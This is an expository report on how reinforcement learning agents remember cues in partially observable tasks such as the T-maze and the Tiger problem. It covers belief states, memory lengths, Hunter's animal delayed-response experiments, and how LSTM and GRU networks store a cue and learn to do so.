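# Memory in reinforcement learning agents for partially observable tasks

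## Tasks in which a needed cue disappears

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to choose actions by rewarding it for good outcomes. Often the agent's task is partially observable, meaning that its current observation does not reveal everything that matters for its choice. A particularly clear example is a task that shows the agent a piece of information once and requires it later, when the agent can no longer observe it. To solve such a task reliably, the agent has to retain the information in some form until it is needed.

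The smallest standard example is the T-maze. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, beside a sign that points left or right. It walks along the corridor, where every cell looks the same, to a junction. The reward is in the arm that the sign pointed to, but the junction looks the same whichever way the sign pointed. The sign is the cue, and the steps during which the agent cannot see it are the delay.

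In 2001 Bakker, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, used a version of this maze to test a recurrent network, and later work has kept returning to it. Each observation is a string of three binary digits: 011 or 110 at the start, depending on where the goal is, then 101 all along the corridor, then 010 at the junction. A correct turn earns 4 and a wrong one −0.1, and either turn ends the run. Standing still also costs 0.1. The program then picks a new goal side at random and the agent starts again. (Bakker's arms run north and south, which changes nothing.)

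### What guessing can achieve, and what one bit can

Take an agent that looks only at what is in front of it. At the junction it sees 010 whichever way the sign pointed, so it has to behave the same way in both cases. It may still randomise. Say it turns left with probability p. In the half of runs where the goal is on the left, it is right with probability p; in the other half, with probability 1 − p. Overall:

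P(correct) = ½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

The p cancels, so always turning left, always turning right and tossing a coin all give a one-half chance of turning correctly. With Bakker's rewards, an agent that does any of these and wastes no steps averages 1.95 per run, compared with 4 for an agent that always turns correctly.

The even split between left and right matters because an agent without memory can exploit an uneven one. If the sign points left in a fraction q of runs, an agent that turns left with probability p regardless of the sign has a success rate of qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Its best strategy is to always pick the more common side, which succeeds 80% of the time when q = 0.8. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve.

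An agent with one bit of storage can make the correct turn every time, in a corridor of any length. At the sign, it stores 1 for left and 0 for right. It leaves the bit unchanged as it walks down the corridor, then turns left on 1 and right on 0 at the junction. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) state the same gap between agents with and without memory for their own variant, the Passive T-Maze, where a correct final turn earns a reward of 1 and falling behind on the way there incurs a small penalty. The best agent earns 1.0 with memory and an average of 0.5 without it.

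One bit is also the minimum memory needed. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives minimum memory requirements for several tasks, including one that consists only of a cue, a wait and a question. For a one-bit cue, the agent needs no memory while the cue is visible, then one bit from the first step without it until the question arrives, however long the wait. The stored bit doesn't affect what the agent does during the wait. The agent in the corridor, for example, walks forward whichever value it has stored, and the value affects its action only at the last step.

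### The reinforcement learning loop

In general, the agent receives an observation o_t at each step t and chooses an action a_t. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward r_t and the next observation. In many tasks this loop repeats until a terminal event, such as a turn at the junction. One such run is called an episode.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

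G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore gives the agent a reason to reach the reward sooner. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and it may be deterministic or give probabilities. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

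The loop does not specify what an observation contains. In a Markov decision process, the easy case, the agent observes the full environment state, meaning the true situation of the task. The next state and the expected reward depend only on this state and the agent's action, so the agent does not need to remember earlier events. The T-maze agent would not need memory if it could see the goal side at the junction.

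A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps all of that and puts a layer of observations between the agent and the state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the definition that most later work cites. It has six parts:

| Symbol | Part | In Bakker's T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| S | The environment states | Each cell of the maze, paired with each goal side |
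| A | The actions | A move in one of four directions |
| T(s, a, s′) | The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | Moves always succeed unless a wall is in the way; the goal side never changes during an episode |
| R(s, a) | The expected immediate reward for action a in state s | 4 for the correct turn, −0.1 for the wrong one or for standing still |
| Ω | The possible observations | 011, 110, 101, 010 |
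| O(s′, a, o) | The probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′ | 101 with certainty in every corridor cell, for either goal side |

One also needs γ and a rule for where episodes start, which in the T-maze is the random draw of the goal side.

The difficulty comes from the last row of the table. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) lays out the maze as two parallel copies of the same 13 cells, one for each goal side. The first observation shows which copy the agent is in. After that, the copies look identical until the reward comes, and the agent can't cross between them.

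### History, memoryless policies and memory states

The history at step t is the full record of the episode so far, h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_t). A memoryless policy, π(a | o_t), uses only the last entry. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a memoryless robot in an office building, which would have to do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Randomness helps the robot somewhat, because it will sometimes make the right choice in a place it can't identify, and because a deterministic policy can send it round the same loop forever. Randomness does not help in the T-maze, where a single decision ends the episode, as the calculation above showed.

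A simple remedy is to give the policy the last k observations instead of one. This is called frame stacking, and programs that play video games from images often use it. It works when the missing information is recent, such as the speed of a ball, but fails once the cue is no longer among the last k observations. Deb and colleagues note that no fixed k is enough for the T-maze. Even in a short corridor, an agent can linger until the last k observations no longer include the sign.

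At the other extreme, the policy could take in the whole history, π(a | h_t). Some policy of this kind is always optimal. But the history grows with every step, and nearly all of it is useless (in the T-maze, a long run of 101s). So agents compress it. A memory state m_t is the information that an agent carries from one step to the next within an episode, and in its usual form the agent updates it a step at a time:

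m_t = f(m_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The policy then chooses an action using m_t, either alone or together with o_t. For the one-bit agent, f copies the cue into the bit at the first step and leaves the bit unchanged after that. In a trained agent, f is typically a neural network, and training, rather than a programmer, determines what m_t stores. The memory state might be the activations that a recurrent network feeds back into itself, a window of past inputs available to an attention mechanism, or an external store. With a full model of the task, one could instead compute the belief state, which is the probability of each environment state given the history.

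This report uses the term "memory state" as Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) do in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. Much of the literature says "hidden state" instead, which is ambiguous because it can also mean the part of the environment that the agent can't see, as it does in Bakker's work. The agent's memory and the unseen part of the environment are easy to confuse in the T-maze, because a successful agent's memory state contains a copy of the one fact about the environment that is out of view. They differ when the agent misreads the sign and its memory state holds the wrong location for the goal.

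### Two things that persist

A trained agent carries information from its past in two places, the weights (the parameters of its network) and the memory state. Training sets the weights over many episodes, and they stay fixed while the trained agent acts. The memory state starts each episode at the same blank value, fills up as the episode goes on, and is usually reset afterwards. Murphy separates the two by time scale. The agent's internal state changes at every step, while the learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters more slowly.

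In the T-maze, the weights can store the rule that a sign on the left means a left turn, because the rule holds in every episode. The memory state has to store which side the sign indicated in the current episode, since the goal side is drawn at random each time and the weights cannot contain it in advance. If the memory state were wiped halfway down the corridor, the agent would have a one-half chance of turning correctly in that episode and would return to perfect performance in the next, whereas wiping the weights would destroy the skill itself.

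This division is not always clear. Bakker's algorithm adjusted the weights at every step of training, including during episodes. Some experiments also deliberately keep the memory state running across several episodes of one task, so that the agent can use information from the first attempt in the second. But the division is clear for a trained agent in an ordinary episodic task, where any information it has about the current episode, beyond what it can currently observe, must be in its memory state or somewhere in the environment.

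### Ways to avoid remembering

Agents can sometimes solve these tasks without memory by keeping the cue in view, which is a problem for task designers. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a three-dimensional game in which the agent stands in a room full of acid, steadily losing health, and must collect objects of the same colour as a signal column. The agent is meant to note the colour and then look for objects. In preliminary experiments, an agent with no memory instead moved so that the column never left its view, even when walls blocked the column from many angles.

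After a cue disappears, the agent's position can still record it. An agent that moves to the left side of the screen when it sees a left cue can later recover the cue by checking where it is. Success on a memory task is therefore evidence of a memory state only to the extent that the task's design prevents such strategies. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) uses a T-maze that prevents the agent from acting on the cue during the delay and then moves the agent to the middle of the maze. In robot manipulation, a policy can similarly encode a cue in its pose, and Li and colleagues test for this separately.

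An agent's failure can also be hard to interpret. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents with memories of varying reliability in a maze where the cue is in a side room. With perfect memory, the agent visits the room, looks at the object there and goes straight to the matching one. With a 40% chance of losing the memory, it gathers more observations of the object. At 70%, it learns to go back and check again after it appears to have forgotten. The agent with no memory never visits the room and guesses. An observer might conclude that this agent failed to explore, but seeing the cue would not have helped it.

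### The main families of task

The T-maze belongs to the delayed-response family, in which the cue determines the right action and the agent must remember it until it can act. In delayed match-to-sample, which psychologists have long used with pigeons, the agent sees a sample, loses sight of it, and must then pick the matching item from several. The sample determines which item to choose, but not which movement to make. In other tasks, the agent must navigate to a place it saw earlier. An example is the Color-Cubes environment in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), which shows the colours of several cubes on a grid, hides them, and rewards the agent for reaching the cube of a given colour. In the fourth family, the agent starts without knowing the rules, such as which of several slot machines pays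 best, and must learn them within the episode by trial and error.

*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev et al., 2024) argues for treating this last family separately, because recalling a fact and adapting to a new task are different abilities, though papers often call both "memory". The separation is useful, although a single task can require both abilities.

### A held fact or a held goal

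A trained agent can pass through a row of identical cells and then turn left, with no cue in view, without having an internal goal of reaching the left arm. The behaviour looks purposeful because it outlasts its stimulus, but the one-bit agent does the same with only a stored fact and a fixed rule for using it. An internal goal would be, roughly, a part of the agent that specifies an outcome and steers behaviour towards it across different circumstances. Textbooks say that every such agent has the goal of maximising its return, but that describes the problem it was trained on, and the trained network may contain no such goal. In the plain T-maze, a memory state that amounts to "the sign pointed left" and one that amounts to "get to the left arm" produce the same walk and the same turn, so distinguishing them takes evidence other than the score.

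## What has to be remembered, and where it can be kept

One bit is enough in the T-maze because the sign is always right and only one relevant fact is ever out of view. In most partially observable tasks, clues may be wrong, several clues may bear on the same fact, or the situation may change without the agent observing it. The standard summary of a history in such tasks is the belief state. It is always sufficient given a correct model of the task, but it often contains much more than the agent needs.

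### The belief state and its update

Let b(s) be the probability that a belief state b gives to environment state s. The word "belief" carries no psychology here, since b is just a list of numbers that add up to 1. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the new probability of each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability of arriving in s′. It adds up the probabilities of reaching s′ from each possible starting state, weighted by how probable that state was. O(s′, a, o) then scales the prediction by how likely the observation is in s′, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

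Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with an agent in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east or west works nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east and does not see the goal, so the belief becomes (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). A second move east, again without seeing the goal, gives (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The agent has seen only identical cells, but it is now probably at the eastern end, because if it had started in either cell west of the goal, it would most likely have reached the goal by now.

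The belief state can replace the history because earlier events in a POMDP affect the future only through the current environment state. If the agent has the right probabilities for that state, further details of the history would not change any prediction, so they could not raise its expected reward. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. The update uses only the old belief, the last action and the new observation, so a belief state is one possible memory state, and the formula above is its update rule.

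The formula requires T and O, but an agent that learns from reward usually has neither. Experiments have to test whether its network learns to encode something like b anyway.

### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues' main example has just two environment states. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points for opening the door to the reward and loses 100 for opening the door to the tiger. It can also listen, for a 1-point penalty, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Once it opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

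Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left, which starts at 0.5. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves p alone and only the observation matters. After one growl on the left,

p = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

After a second growl on the left,

p = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two terms in the denominator are equal and p returns to 0.5. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100:

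| Growls so far | p | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| One left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| One left, one right | 0.5 | −45 |

After a single growl, the agent does better to listen again, which loses 1, than to open the opposite door, which loses 6.5 on average. After two growls on the same side, opening the opposite door is worthwhile, although the agent will still meet the tiger about once in 33 attempts. Remembering only the most probable environment state would therefore not be enough. That state is "tiger on the left" after either one or two growls from the left, but the agent should listen again after one and open the right-hand door after two.

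### When a few internal states are enough

An agent that tracks p exactly has to store a real number and update it at every step. In the Tiger problem it can do equally well by counting growls. Each growl on the left multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by 0.85/0.15, and each growl on the right divides them by the same amount, so p depends only on how many more growls came from one side than from the other. Kaelbling and colleagues' algorithm finds the best policy, which is to listen until one side has had two more growls than the other and then open the opposite door.

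This policy can be carried out by a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of internal states, an action for each, and a rule that picks the next internal state from the current one and the latest observation. The Tiger controller needs five internal states. In three of them the agent listens, because it has heard equally many growls from each side, one more from the left, or one more from the right. In the other two it opens a door and then returns to the starting state. The controller only has to remember which of the five states it is in, which takes three bits. It stores no probabilities and does no arithmetic.

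The agent loses nothing in this case because the best policy divides the possible beliefs into a few ranges. Every belief in a range has the same best action, and any given observation moves all of them into the same next range, so the agent doesn't need to remember where in the range its belief lies. The one-bit agent in the T-maze is an even simpler controller of this kind. A full belief state there would also track the agent's position, but to choose its actions the agent only needs to know whether it is in the corridor or at the junction, and it can tell that from its observations.

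The number of environment states is a poor guide to how large a controller has to be. Kaelbling and colleagues lower the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65% and change nothing else. A lead of two growls on one side now gives a probability of only 0.78 that the tiger is there, and the best policy is to wait for a lead of five, which gives 0.96. The controller needs nine listening states instead of three, although the environment still has only two states. Less reliable observations require more memory because the agent has to accumulate more of them before acting. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no general limit on how large the best controller can be for a problem of a given size, and for some problems their method can only approximate the best policy.

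### How far back an agent must look

A controller's size measures how much an agent has to store. Ni and colleagues define four memory lengths to measure how old the relevant information is. Each is the smallest n for which the last n observations, together with the actions taken between them, serve a particular purpose as well as the whole history does.

| Memory length | What the last n observations must settle |
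|---|---|
| Reward memory length | The expected reward for each action now |
| Transition memory length | The probabilities of the next observation after each action |
| Policy memory length | The probabilities with which a given policy chooses each action |
| Value memory length | The expected return of each action, if the agent follows a given policy afterwards |

The current observation counts as one of the n, so a memoryless policy has a policy memory length of at most 1. The first two lengths depend only on the task, and the last two also depend on the policy.

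The lengths that matter to a designer are the last two, for an optimal policy, and these are hard to compute without first solving the task. Ni and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds them using the two that are easier to work out. If π* is an optimal policy with the shortest possible policy memory length, then

policy memory length of π* ≤ value memory length of π* ≤ max(reward memory length, transition memory length)

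The proof of the first inequality is by contradiction. Suppose the last n observations determine the expected return of every action under π*. An agent could then use only those observations to pick the action with the highest expected return. This policy would be at least as good as π* and would have a policy memory length of at most n. If π* had a policy memory length greater than n, it would not have the shortest memory length of all the optimal policies, contrary to the assumption.

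The second inequality follows from writing the expected return as a sum of future rewards. Predicting these rewards requires knowing how rewards arise, how observations follow one another, and what the policy will do later. The first two depend on history no further back than the reward and transition memory lengths. The policy's next choice comes one step in the future, so if the policy uses the last k observations, that choice depends on only the most recent k − 1 observations available now. The value memory length is therefore at most the largest of the reward length, the transition length and k − 1. But the first inequality makes the value memory length at least k, so k − 1 cannot be the largest of the three, which gives the bound in the theorem.

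The theorem implies the familiar result that some memoryless policy is optimal in any Markov decision process. The current observation in such a process is the full environment state, so the reward and transition lengths are both at most 1.

The bound can also be very loose. For example, a task might score the agent at every step on its current observation and action, but give it only the sum of those scores, as a reward at the end. Suppose the next observation also depends only on the current observation and action. The final reward depends on the entire episode, so the reward memory length is T, the number of steps in the episode. But the agent's next action can't change the scores it already has. Those scores add the same constant to the expected return of every action, so they don't affect which action is best, and the optimal policy needs no memory.

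Memory length also differs from the amount stored, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. In the Tiger problem, no fixed window of recent growls is long enough, but a controller with five internal states handles every sequence. Suppose the growls have alternated between left and right for longer than the window lasts, and the latest came from the right. If the very first growl came from the left, the two sides are now level. If it came from the right, the right is one ahead. When the next growl also comes from the right, the agent should keep listening in the first case and open the left-hand door in the second, but the window looks the same in both.

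### Remembering and assigning credit

An agent that learns from reward faces a second problem of distance, called credit assignment. It has to work out which of its earlier actions, or which pieces of stored information, led to a later reward. Ni and colleagues measure this distance with a separate length. Given a history and a policy, an action is greedy if no other action has a higher expected return. The credit assignment length of that history is the smallest n for which some greedy action gives a strictly higher expected total over the next n rewards than every non-greedy action. This is how long the agent must wait before a good choice brings more expected reward than a bad one. The length for a policy is the longest for any history the policy can produce, and the length for a task is the shortest for any optimal policy.

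Credit assignment length is how long a decision takes to affect the reward, while memory length is how far back the information needed for a decision lies. If a task's only reward comes at step T, a good first action doesn't affect the reward until then, so the credit assignment length is T. If every mistake reduces the reward immediately, the length is 1.

Ni and colleagues built two versions of the T-maze to separate memory length from credit assignment length. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at the sign and has exactly enough time to walk the T − 1 steps to the junction and make one turn. At each step before the turn, it loses 1/(T − 1) if it is behind schedule, and it earns 1 for turning correctly. The last decision depends on the first observation, so the memory length is T. But every mistake lowers the next reward, either through a penalty in the corridor or through the missing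 1 at the junction, so the credit assignment length is 1.

In the Active T-Maze, the sign is one step to the left of the start, and the agent can't see it from there. The schedule allows for the detour, so an agent can go left, read the sign and then walk right without losing any reward on the way. It collects the same rewards as an agent that goes right immediately until the final turn, where it earns 1 and the other agent earns 0.5 on average. The first step to the left therefore increases the reward only at step T. Memory length and credit assignment length are both T.

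Moving the sign by one step makes the task much harder to learn, because reading the sign raises the reward only if the agent can already carry the information to the junction and use it there, and learning to carry it is useful only if the agent has read the sign. Ni and colleagues' best agents solved Passive T-Mazes of 1,500 steps but failed Active ones of 250, so the difficulty does not come only from the length of the wait. Bakker's original maze is closer to the active kind, even though the agent starts beside the sign, because the maze does not penalise walking back towards the start, and such a wasted step may affect the reward only much later.

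### Answers stored in actions and surroundings

The memory lengths cover actions as well as observations, which matters in a task called Repeat First. Episodes can last 831 steps, and at each step the agent earns reward for an action that matches the first observation. The reward memory length is T, since the correct action always depends on step 1. But Ni and colleagues point out in their appendix that the optimal policy can have a memory length of just 2, because the agent can choose the correct action once and then keep repeating its previous action.

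An agent can score perfectly on Repeat First while remembering nothing older than its previous action, because each action repeats the first observation and so carries that information to the next step. This works only if the agent receives its last action as an input, as many agents do. One wrong action loses the information, and the agent will keep repeating the mistake unless it has also stored the first observation elsewhere. An agent that explores by occasionally acting at random would have this problem during training.

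Objects in the environment can also store information. In the Key-to-Door task, the agent can pick up a key in the first phase, collects apples in the second, and reaches a door in the third. The final reward depends on whether it took the key, so the reward memory length is T. But the policy needs little memory, because the environment records whether the agent has the key, and the agent should head for the door in the last phase either way.

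*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formalizes how an agent's surroundings can store information. It defines an artifact as an observation whose presence guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page when she stops reading, so whenever she sees a folded page, she must have seen that page unfolded before. The main theorem is that for any history of m > 1 observations that includes an artifact, there is a sequence of m − 1 observations that carries exactly as much information about the next observation. An agent can drop the earlier observation from its record because the artifact already implies it.

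The definition is broad enough that an artifact need not record anything useful. In Bakker's T-maze, the junction is an artifact of the corridor because an agent can reach it only by walking along the corridor. By the theorem, the history can therefore be shortened by one observation, but seeing the junction doesn't tell the agent what the sign showed. An artifact could replace the agent's memory of the sign only if its appearance depended on what the sign showed. An arrow scratched into the floor beside the sign would do this if it pointed in the direction the sign indicated and was visible from the junction.

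Martin and colleagues also ran experiments in which agents searched a 13 × 13 grid for a goal, guided by small, noisy images of the cells around them. A path was visible on the floor in some runs but not in others. They tested whether a smaller agent with the path could match a larger one without it. In one comparison, a linear agent with 16 weights per action that could see the shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The benefit also appeared with some, but not all, of the less direct paths they tried.

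These results concern a different kind of memory from the one that solves the T-maze. Martin and colleagues measure capacity by the number of weights, and their agents choose each action from the current image without carrying a memory state. The experiments therefore show that visible paths can reduce the number of weights an agent needs to learn a route, but not that they can replace a memory state. In the runs with a fixed path, the experimenters drew the path, so it worked more like a signpost than a record of the agent's actions. The linear agents with fewer weights also saw a smaller part of the image, so size and field of view varied together. Another experiment comes closer to storage by the agent, because the path forms as the agent moves. The reward does not encourage the agent to leave a trail, and Martin and colleagues conclude that agents can come to rely on their surroundings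 in this way without any design or incentive to do so.

### Bodies that point at the answer

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with animals more than a century ago. In *The delayed reaction in animals and children*, Hunter (1913) studied how long a subject could wait between a signal and its response. Watson (1914) describes the procedure in *Behavior*. A light came on in one of three boxes, to the left, in front or to the right, and the animal learned to go to the lit box for food. Learning this took the rats between 160 and 480 trials. Hunter then held the animal back until the light was off, and lengthened the delay before releasing it. An animal that guessed would be right a third of the time.

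| Subjects | Longest delay | What the correct responses depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 10 seconds | Keeping the body turned towards the box |
| Raccoons | 25 seconds | The same in most cases, but not all |
| Dogs | 5 minutes | Keeping the body turned towards the box |
| Children | 25 minutes | No fixed posture |

A rat that moved about during the delay and lost its orientation might enter any of the boxes. Graham's (1958) memoir *Walter Samuel Hunter* describes the successful rat as "following his nose". Watson explains this as a chain of reflexes. The light makes the animal turn and crouch, the sensations of crouching keep it still, and when the door opens it walks in the direction it is already facing. The longest possible delay then depends on how long the animal can hold its position despite noises, changes in the light and insect bites.

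Ranking the animals by delay is therefore misleading. The dogs waited twelve times as long as the raccoons, but all of the dogs' correct responses depended on posture, while some of the raccoons' did not. A long delay can show that an animal is good at keeping still. According to *Comparative cognition in the 1930s* (Dewsbury, 2000), the primatologist Robert Yerkes's group later used imposed delays as a primary test of whether chimpanzees could represent things symbolically. Hunter's dogs show why a correct response after a delay is weak evidence of this unless the experimenter rules out posture.

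Some raccoons turned away during the delay, or heard loud noises, and still chose correctly. Watson attributed the children's success to language, since a child can say "the box in front" to itself and then go and play, but he could not explain the raccoons' success this way. He suspected that the lamp had warmed the box and spread its smell, which Hunter had not sufficiently controlled for. If so, the cue would have remained throughout the delay. Hunter classed responses that survived a change of posture as evidence of what he called a symbolic process. In 1915 and 1916 he also observed his daughter between 13 and 16 months old, and as Graham reports, she too could respond correctly after her body had turned. Few children of that age could put the answer into words, which makes Watson's appeal to language less convincing.

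Hunter later devised a maze in which facing the correct way would not help. The animal repeatedly returns to one choice point and has to turn right, right, left, left, with no cue there for which turn comes next. Copying the last action, as in Repeat First, also fails, because a right turn is followed once by another right and once by a left. An animal relying on its past turns has to remember the last two. Graham reports that rats managed this with difficulty, if at all, while children and what he calls higher animals could learn it.

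Tests on zoo primates in the early 1930s examined whether the animals relied on posture during a delay. *Comparative behavior of primates. I. Delayed reaction tests on primates* (1932) reported tests of 24 animals, from a lemur to an orang-utan, with delays from zero to more than three minutes. Performance improved from the lemur and the South American monkeys up to the apes, but individuals differed markedly. In a follow-up, *Comparative behavior of primates. III. Complicated delayed reaction tests on primates*, Harlow (1932) disoriented and distracted the animals during the delay. Their performance showed that they were not relying on gross body orientation.

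This rules out the strategy of Hunter's rats, but not every strategy that relies on the body. Harlow still thought the simplest explanation was Hunter's idea that the animals retained some trace of the sensations of movement. In another test, Harlow gave the animals two delayed-reaction problems at the same time. Some of the monkeys from Africa and Asia solved both, while the lemurs and South American monkeys did not. Posture is an even less likely explanation for these successes, since an animal cannot keep its body pointed at two containers at once.

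## How a recurrent network holds a cue and learns to do so

A rat that keeps its body turned towards the lit box stores the cue in its posture. A recurrent network stores it in numbers that it feeds back into itself. In the simplest version, the update is

h_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b)

Here h_t is the memory state and x_t is the input, which is the observation and often the previous action. W_x and W_h are weight matrices, b is a list of constants called biases, and tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1. The network recomputes its entire memory state at every step, so a cue survives only if the weights reproduce it each time as new corridor observations arrive.

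### One cue in an LSTM

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a store that by default changes little from one time step to the next. Three gates, each a number between 0 and 1, control what enters the store, what stays and what the rest of the network can read. The equations below follow *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018), except that u_t stands for the output gate, because o_t already means the observation. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

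| Part | Equation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Input gate | i_t = σ(W_xi x_t + W_hi h_{t−1} + b_i) | How much new content to write |
| Forget gate | f_t = σ(W_xf x_t + W_hf h_{t−1} + b_f) | How much old content to keep |
| New content | c̃_t = tanh(W_xc x_t + W_hc h_{t−1} + b_c) | What the network could write at this step |
| Cell | c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t c̃_t | The store itself |
| Output gate | u_t = σ(W_xo x_t + W_ho h_{t−1} + b_o) | How much of the store to expose |
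| Output | h_t = u_t tanh(c_t) | What the policy and the next step's gates read |

The memory state consists of c_t and h_t together. A single cell with hand-picked weights is enough for Bakker's T-maze. Call the three digits of the observation x₁, x₂ and x₃, and suppose that 110 means the goal is on the left and 011 means it is on the right. Ignore h_{t−1} and set

- the input gate to σ(20x₂ − 10), which is almost 1 when the middle digit is 1 and almost 0 otherwise
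- the new content to tanh(3(x₁ − x₃)), which is about +1 for 110, about −1 for 011 and exactly 0 for 101 and 010
- the forget gate to 0.99 at every step
- the output gate to σ(20(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) − 10), which is almost 1 at the junction and almost 0 everywhere else.

When the agent sees a left-pointing sign, the input gate opens and the cell goes from 0 to about +1. In the corridor the middle digit is 0, so the input gate stays shut and each step only multiplies the cell by 0.99. After ten steps the cell is at about 0.90. At the junction the output gate opens and h_t becomes tanh(0.90), or about 0.72. The policy turns left if h_t is positive and right if it is negative.

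The input gate isn't needed here, because the new content is 0 throughout the corridor. It matters in Bakker's noisy version of the maze, where the first and last digits in the corridor are random numbers between 0 and 1. The new content then varies from step to step, and only a closed input gate keeps it out of the cell.

*Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that a trained gate is a smooth function of the input and the previous memory state, so it is probably partly open much of the time. Gates that were always fully open or fully shut would also disrupt training, which works by making small adjustments.

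### How long a stored value lasts

If the forget gate stays at f and the network writes nothing new, a stored value shrinks to f^N of its original size after N steps. Small differences in f matter a great deal:

| Forget gate | Bias that produces it | Left after 100 steps | Left after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 90% | 37% |

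The 37% appears again because (1 − 1/τ)^τ is close to 1/e, or 0.37, when τ is large. A forget gate of 1 − 1/τ therefore gives the cell a time scale of about τ steps.

A shrunken value may still be usable. In a noiseless corridor, the sign of a cell that has decayed from +1 to +0.00004 still gives the answer, and a large weight could amplify it. The trouble comes from whatever else enters the cell. This is easiest to see in the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM in which one gate does both jobs. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write its update as

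h_t = (1 − z_t) h_{t−1} + z_t h̃_t

where z_t is the update gate and h̃_t is the new content, computed from the input and the old memory state. (A second gate controls how much of the old state goes into h̃_t.) Suppose z_t stays at 0.01 and the corridor always produces the same new content. After 100 steps, the memory state is 37% cue and 63% corridor. After 1,000 it is almost entirely corridor.

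Tallec and Ollivier used this arithmetic to choose starting values. If the longest delay is likely to be about τ_max steps, they set each forget gate's bias to the logarithm of a random number between 1 and τ_max − 1, and the input gate's bias to the negative of that bias, so the cells start with a range of time scales. Previously, people commonly started with a forget bias of 1 or 2, which gives gate values of 0.73 or 0.88 and time scales of under ten steps. In supervised tests that required copying symbols after a long gap, Tallec and Ollivier's starting values did far better than the standard ones in every case but the easiest, where both did well.

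The table describes passive storage, in which a value simply sits in the cell. A network can also refresh what it holds. Wang and colleagues give an example of a GRU unit that replaces half of its content at every step:

w_t = ½ w_{t−1} + ½ tanh(2w_{t−1})

The unit can keep its value indefinitely, although the arithmetic above suggests it should forget within a few steps. If w is about 0.96, tanh(2w) is also about 0.96, so the unit replaces half of its content with an identical value and doesn't change. The same is true at −0.96. An input that pushes the unit to one side or the other would therefore leave it there, so even the simplest recurrent network can hold one bit. Researchers add gates more to help the network learn than to help it hold information.

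### From the reward back to the cue

The agent must learn to store the sign using only the reward it receives after the turn. The learning algorithm uses this reward to work out how to change the weights. A policy gradient method raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. To do this, it needs the gradient for each weight, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the action probabilities.

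The probability of turning left depends on the cell's value at the junction, which depends on its value one step earlier, and so on back to the sign. Backpropagation through time applies the chain rule along this sequence in reverse. Along the direct path through an LSTM cell, each step contributes one factor, its forget gate:

∂c_junction / ∂c_sign = f · f · … · f = f^N

The fraction of the cue that reaches the junction is therefore also the fraction of the learning signal that gets back to the sign. With a forget gate of 0.99 and a corridor of 100 steps, both are 37%. With a starting forget-gate bias of 1 and a corridor of 50 steps, both are about 0.0000002, so the weights that write the cue receive almost no learning signal.

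The light-switch unit's content doesn't fade, but a small change to it does, because the unit returns to 0.96 after any slight push. Each step multiplies the gradient by ½ + (1 − 0.96²), or about 0.58, so after 100 steps it is around 10⁻²⁴. Tallec and Ollivier describe this as a dilemma, because the stability that makes a memory reliable also makes the gradient vanish. In simple recurrent networks the product of these factors can also grow out of control. An LSTM cell with a forget gate near 1 avoids both problems.

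The distance the gradient travels back through time is separate from the credit assignment length. In the Passive T-Maze, the credit assignment length is only one step, but the gradient still has to pass back through every step in the corridor to reach the weights that stored the cue.

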